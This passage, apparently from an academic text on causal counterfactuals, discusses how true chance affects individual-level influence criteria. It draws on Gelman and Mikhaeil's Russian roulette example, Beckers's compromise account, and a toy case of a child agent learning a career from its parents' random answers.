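So far, we have assumed that each parent's two possible answers are fixed, even if nobody could find out both. The answers might instead depend on true chance. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how much this can matter. A player must spin and fire either a gun with six chambers or a gun with seven, each holding one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is the better choice because it is less likely to kill the player. Suppose, though, that we treat the result of each gun as a fixed fact about the player, with the two results independent.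 Switching from six chambers to seven then saves the player with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills the player with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Under a rule that counts harm twice as heavily as benefit, the player should therefore stay with the more dangerous gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two antidotes to a deadly snakebite. One fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the seventh with an unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as before, but switching antidotes now means that particular people die who would otherwise have survived, so some reluctance to switch is at least understandable. With the guns, no such people exist before the spin. Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore recommend averaging over the chance within each case before comparing the options.

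Parents who already have an answer are like the snakebite patients, and parents who each toss a coin when the child asks are like the guns. If a child asks its mother and hears "banker", we can't say that asking her rather than its father changed the outcome, because the father never tossed his coin. There may be no fact about how his coin would have landed, in which case the individual effect is undefined, not just unknown.

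Designers could follow Gelman and Mikhaeil in comparing chances instead of answers. Each parent has a one-half chance of saying "banker", so the choice of parent makes no difference. This is the average criterion applied within each world. It still detects influence in world BD, where the chances are 1 and 0.

Another option is to keep the individual criterion and split the chancy world into deterministic ones, which Armstrong showed is always possible. But the result depends on the split, just as it depended on the choice of noise for a language model. The parents always agree if one imagined coin decides both their answers, but disagree half the time if each has a separate coin. If their answers really are random, neither description is the correct one.

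*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise between Pearl and Dawid that also underlies Beckers's account of language models. If a model includes every real cause, the actual answer stays fixed, and the answer to any question that wasn't asked keeps the probability it had before, as if a separate coin decided each answer. Beckers doesn't claim that these coins exist, but treats them as independent so that the model doesn't include connections that nothing in the world produces. Dawid once suggested the same assumption for models that include every cause.

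The choice of description also affects whether the agent can learn. Suppose the correct career is whatever the mother would say if asked, and she tosses a coin when the child asks. If designers model this as a single world in which her answer is random, the child can't learn from her answer which world it is in, so its estimate stays at one half and it ignores the answer it was supposed to follow. Under Beckers's proposal, the mother's actual answer determines the correct career if the child asks her, while each of her possible answers keeps a probability of one half if the child asks its father instead.

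Beckers argues that chance is a problem beyond quantum physics, even if brains and computers are deterministic at the level that matters. The outcomes of a deterministic system can still be a matter of chance when we describe it in broader terms, and nobody has decided how to translate a concept such as "being grateful" into a description of particles. "What the user wants" is probably such a concept, since people partly form their preferences as they answer.
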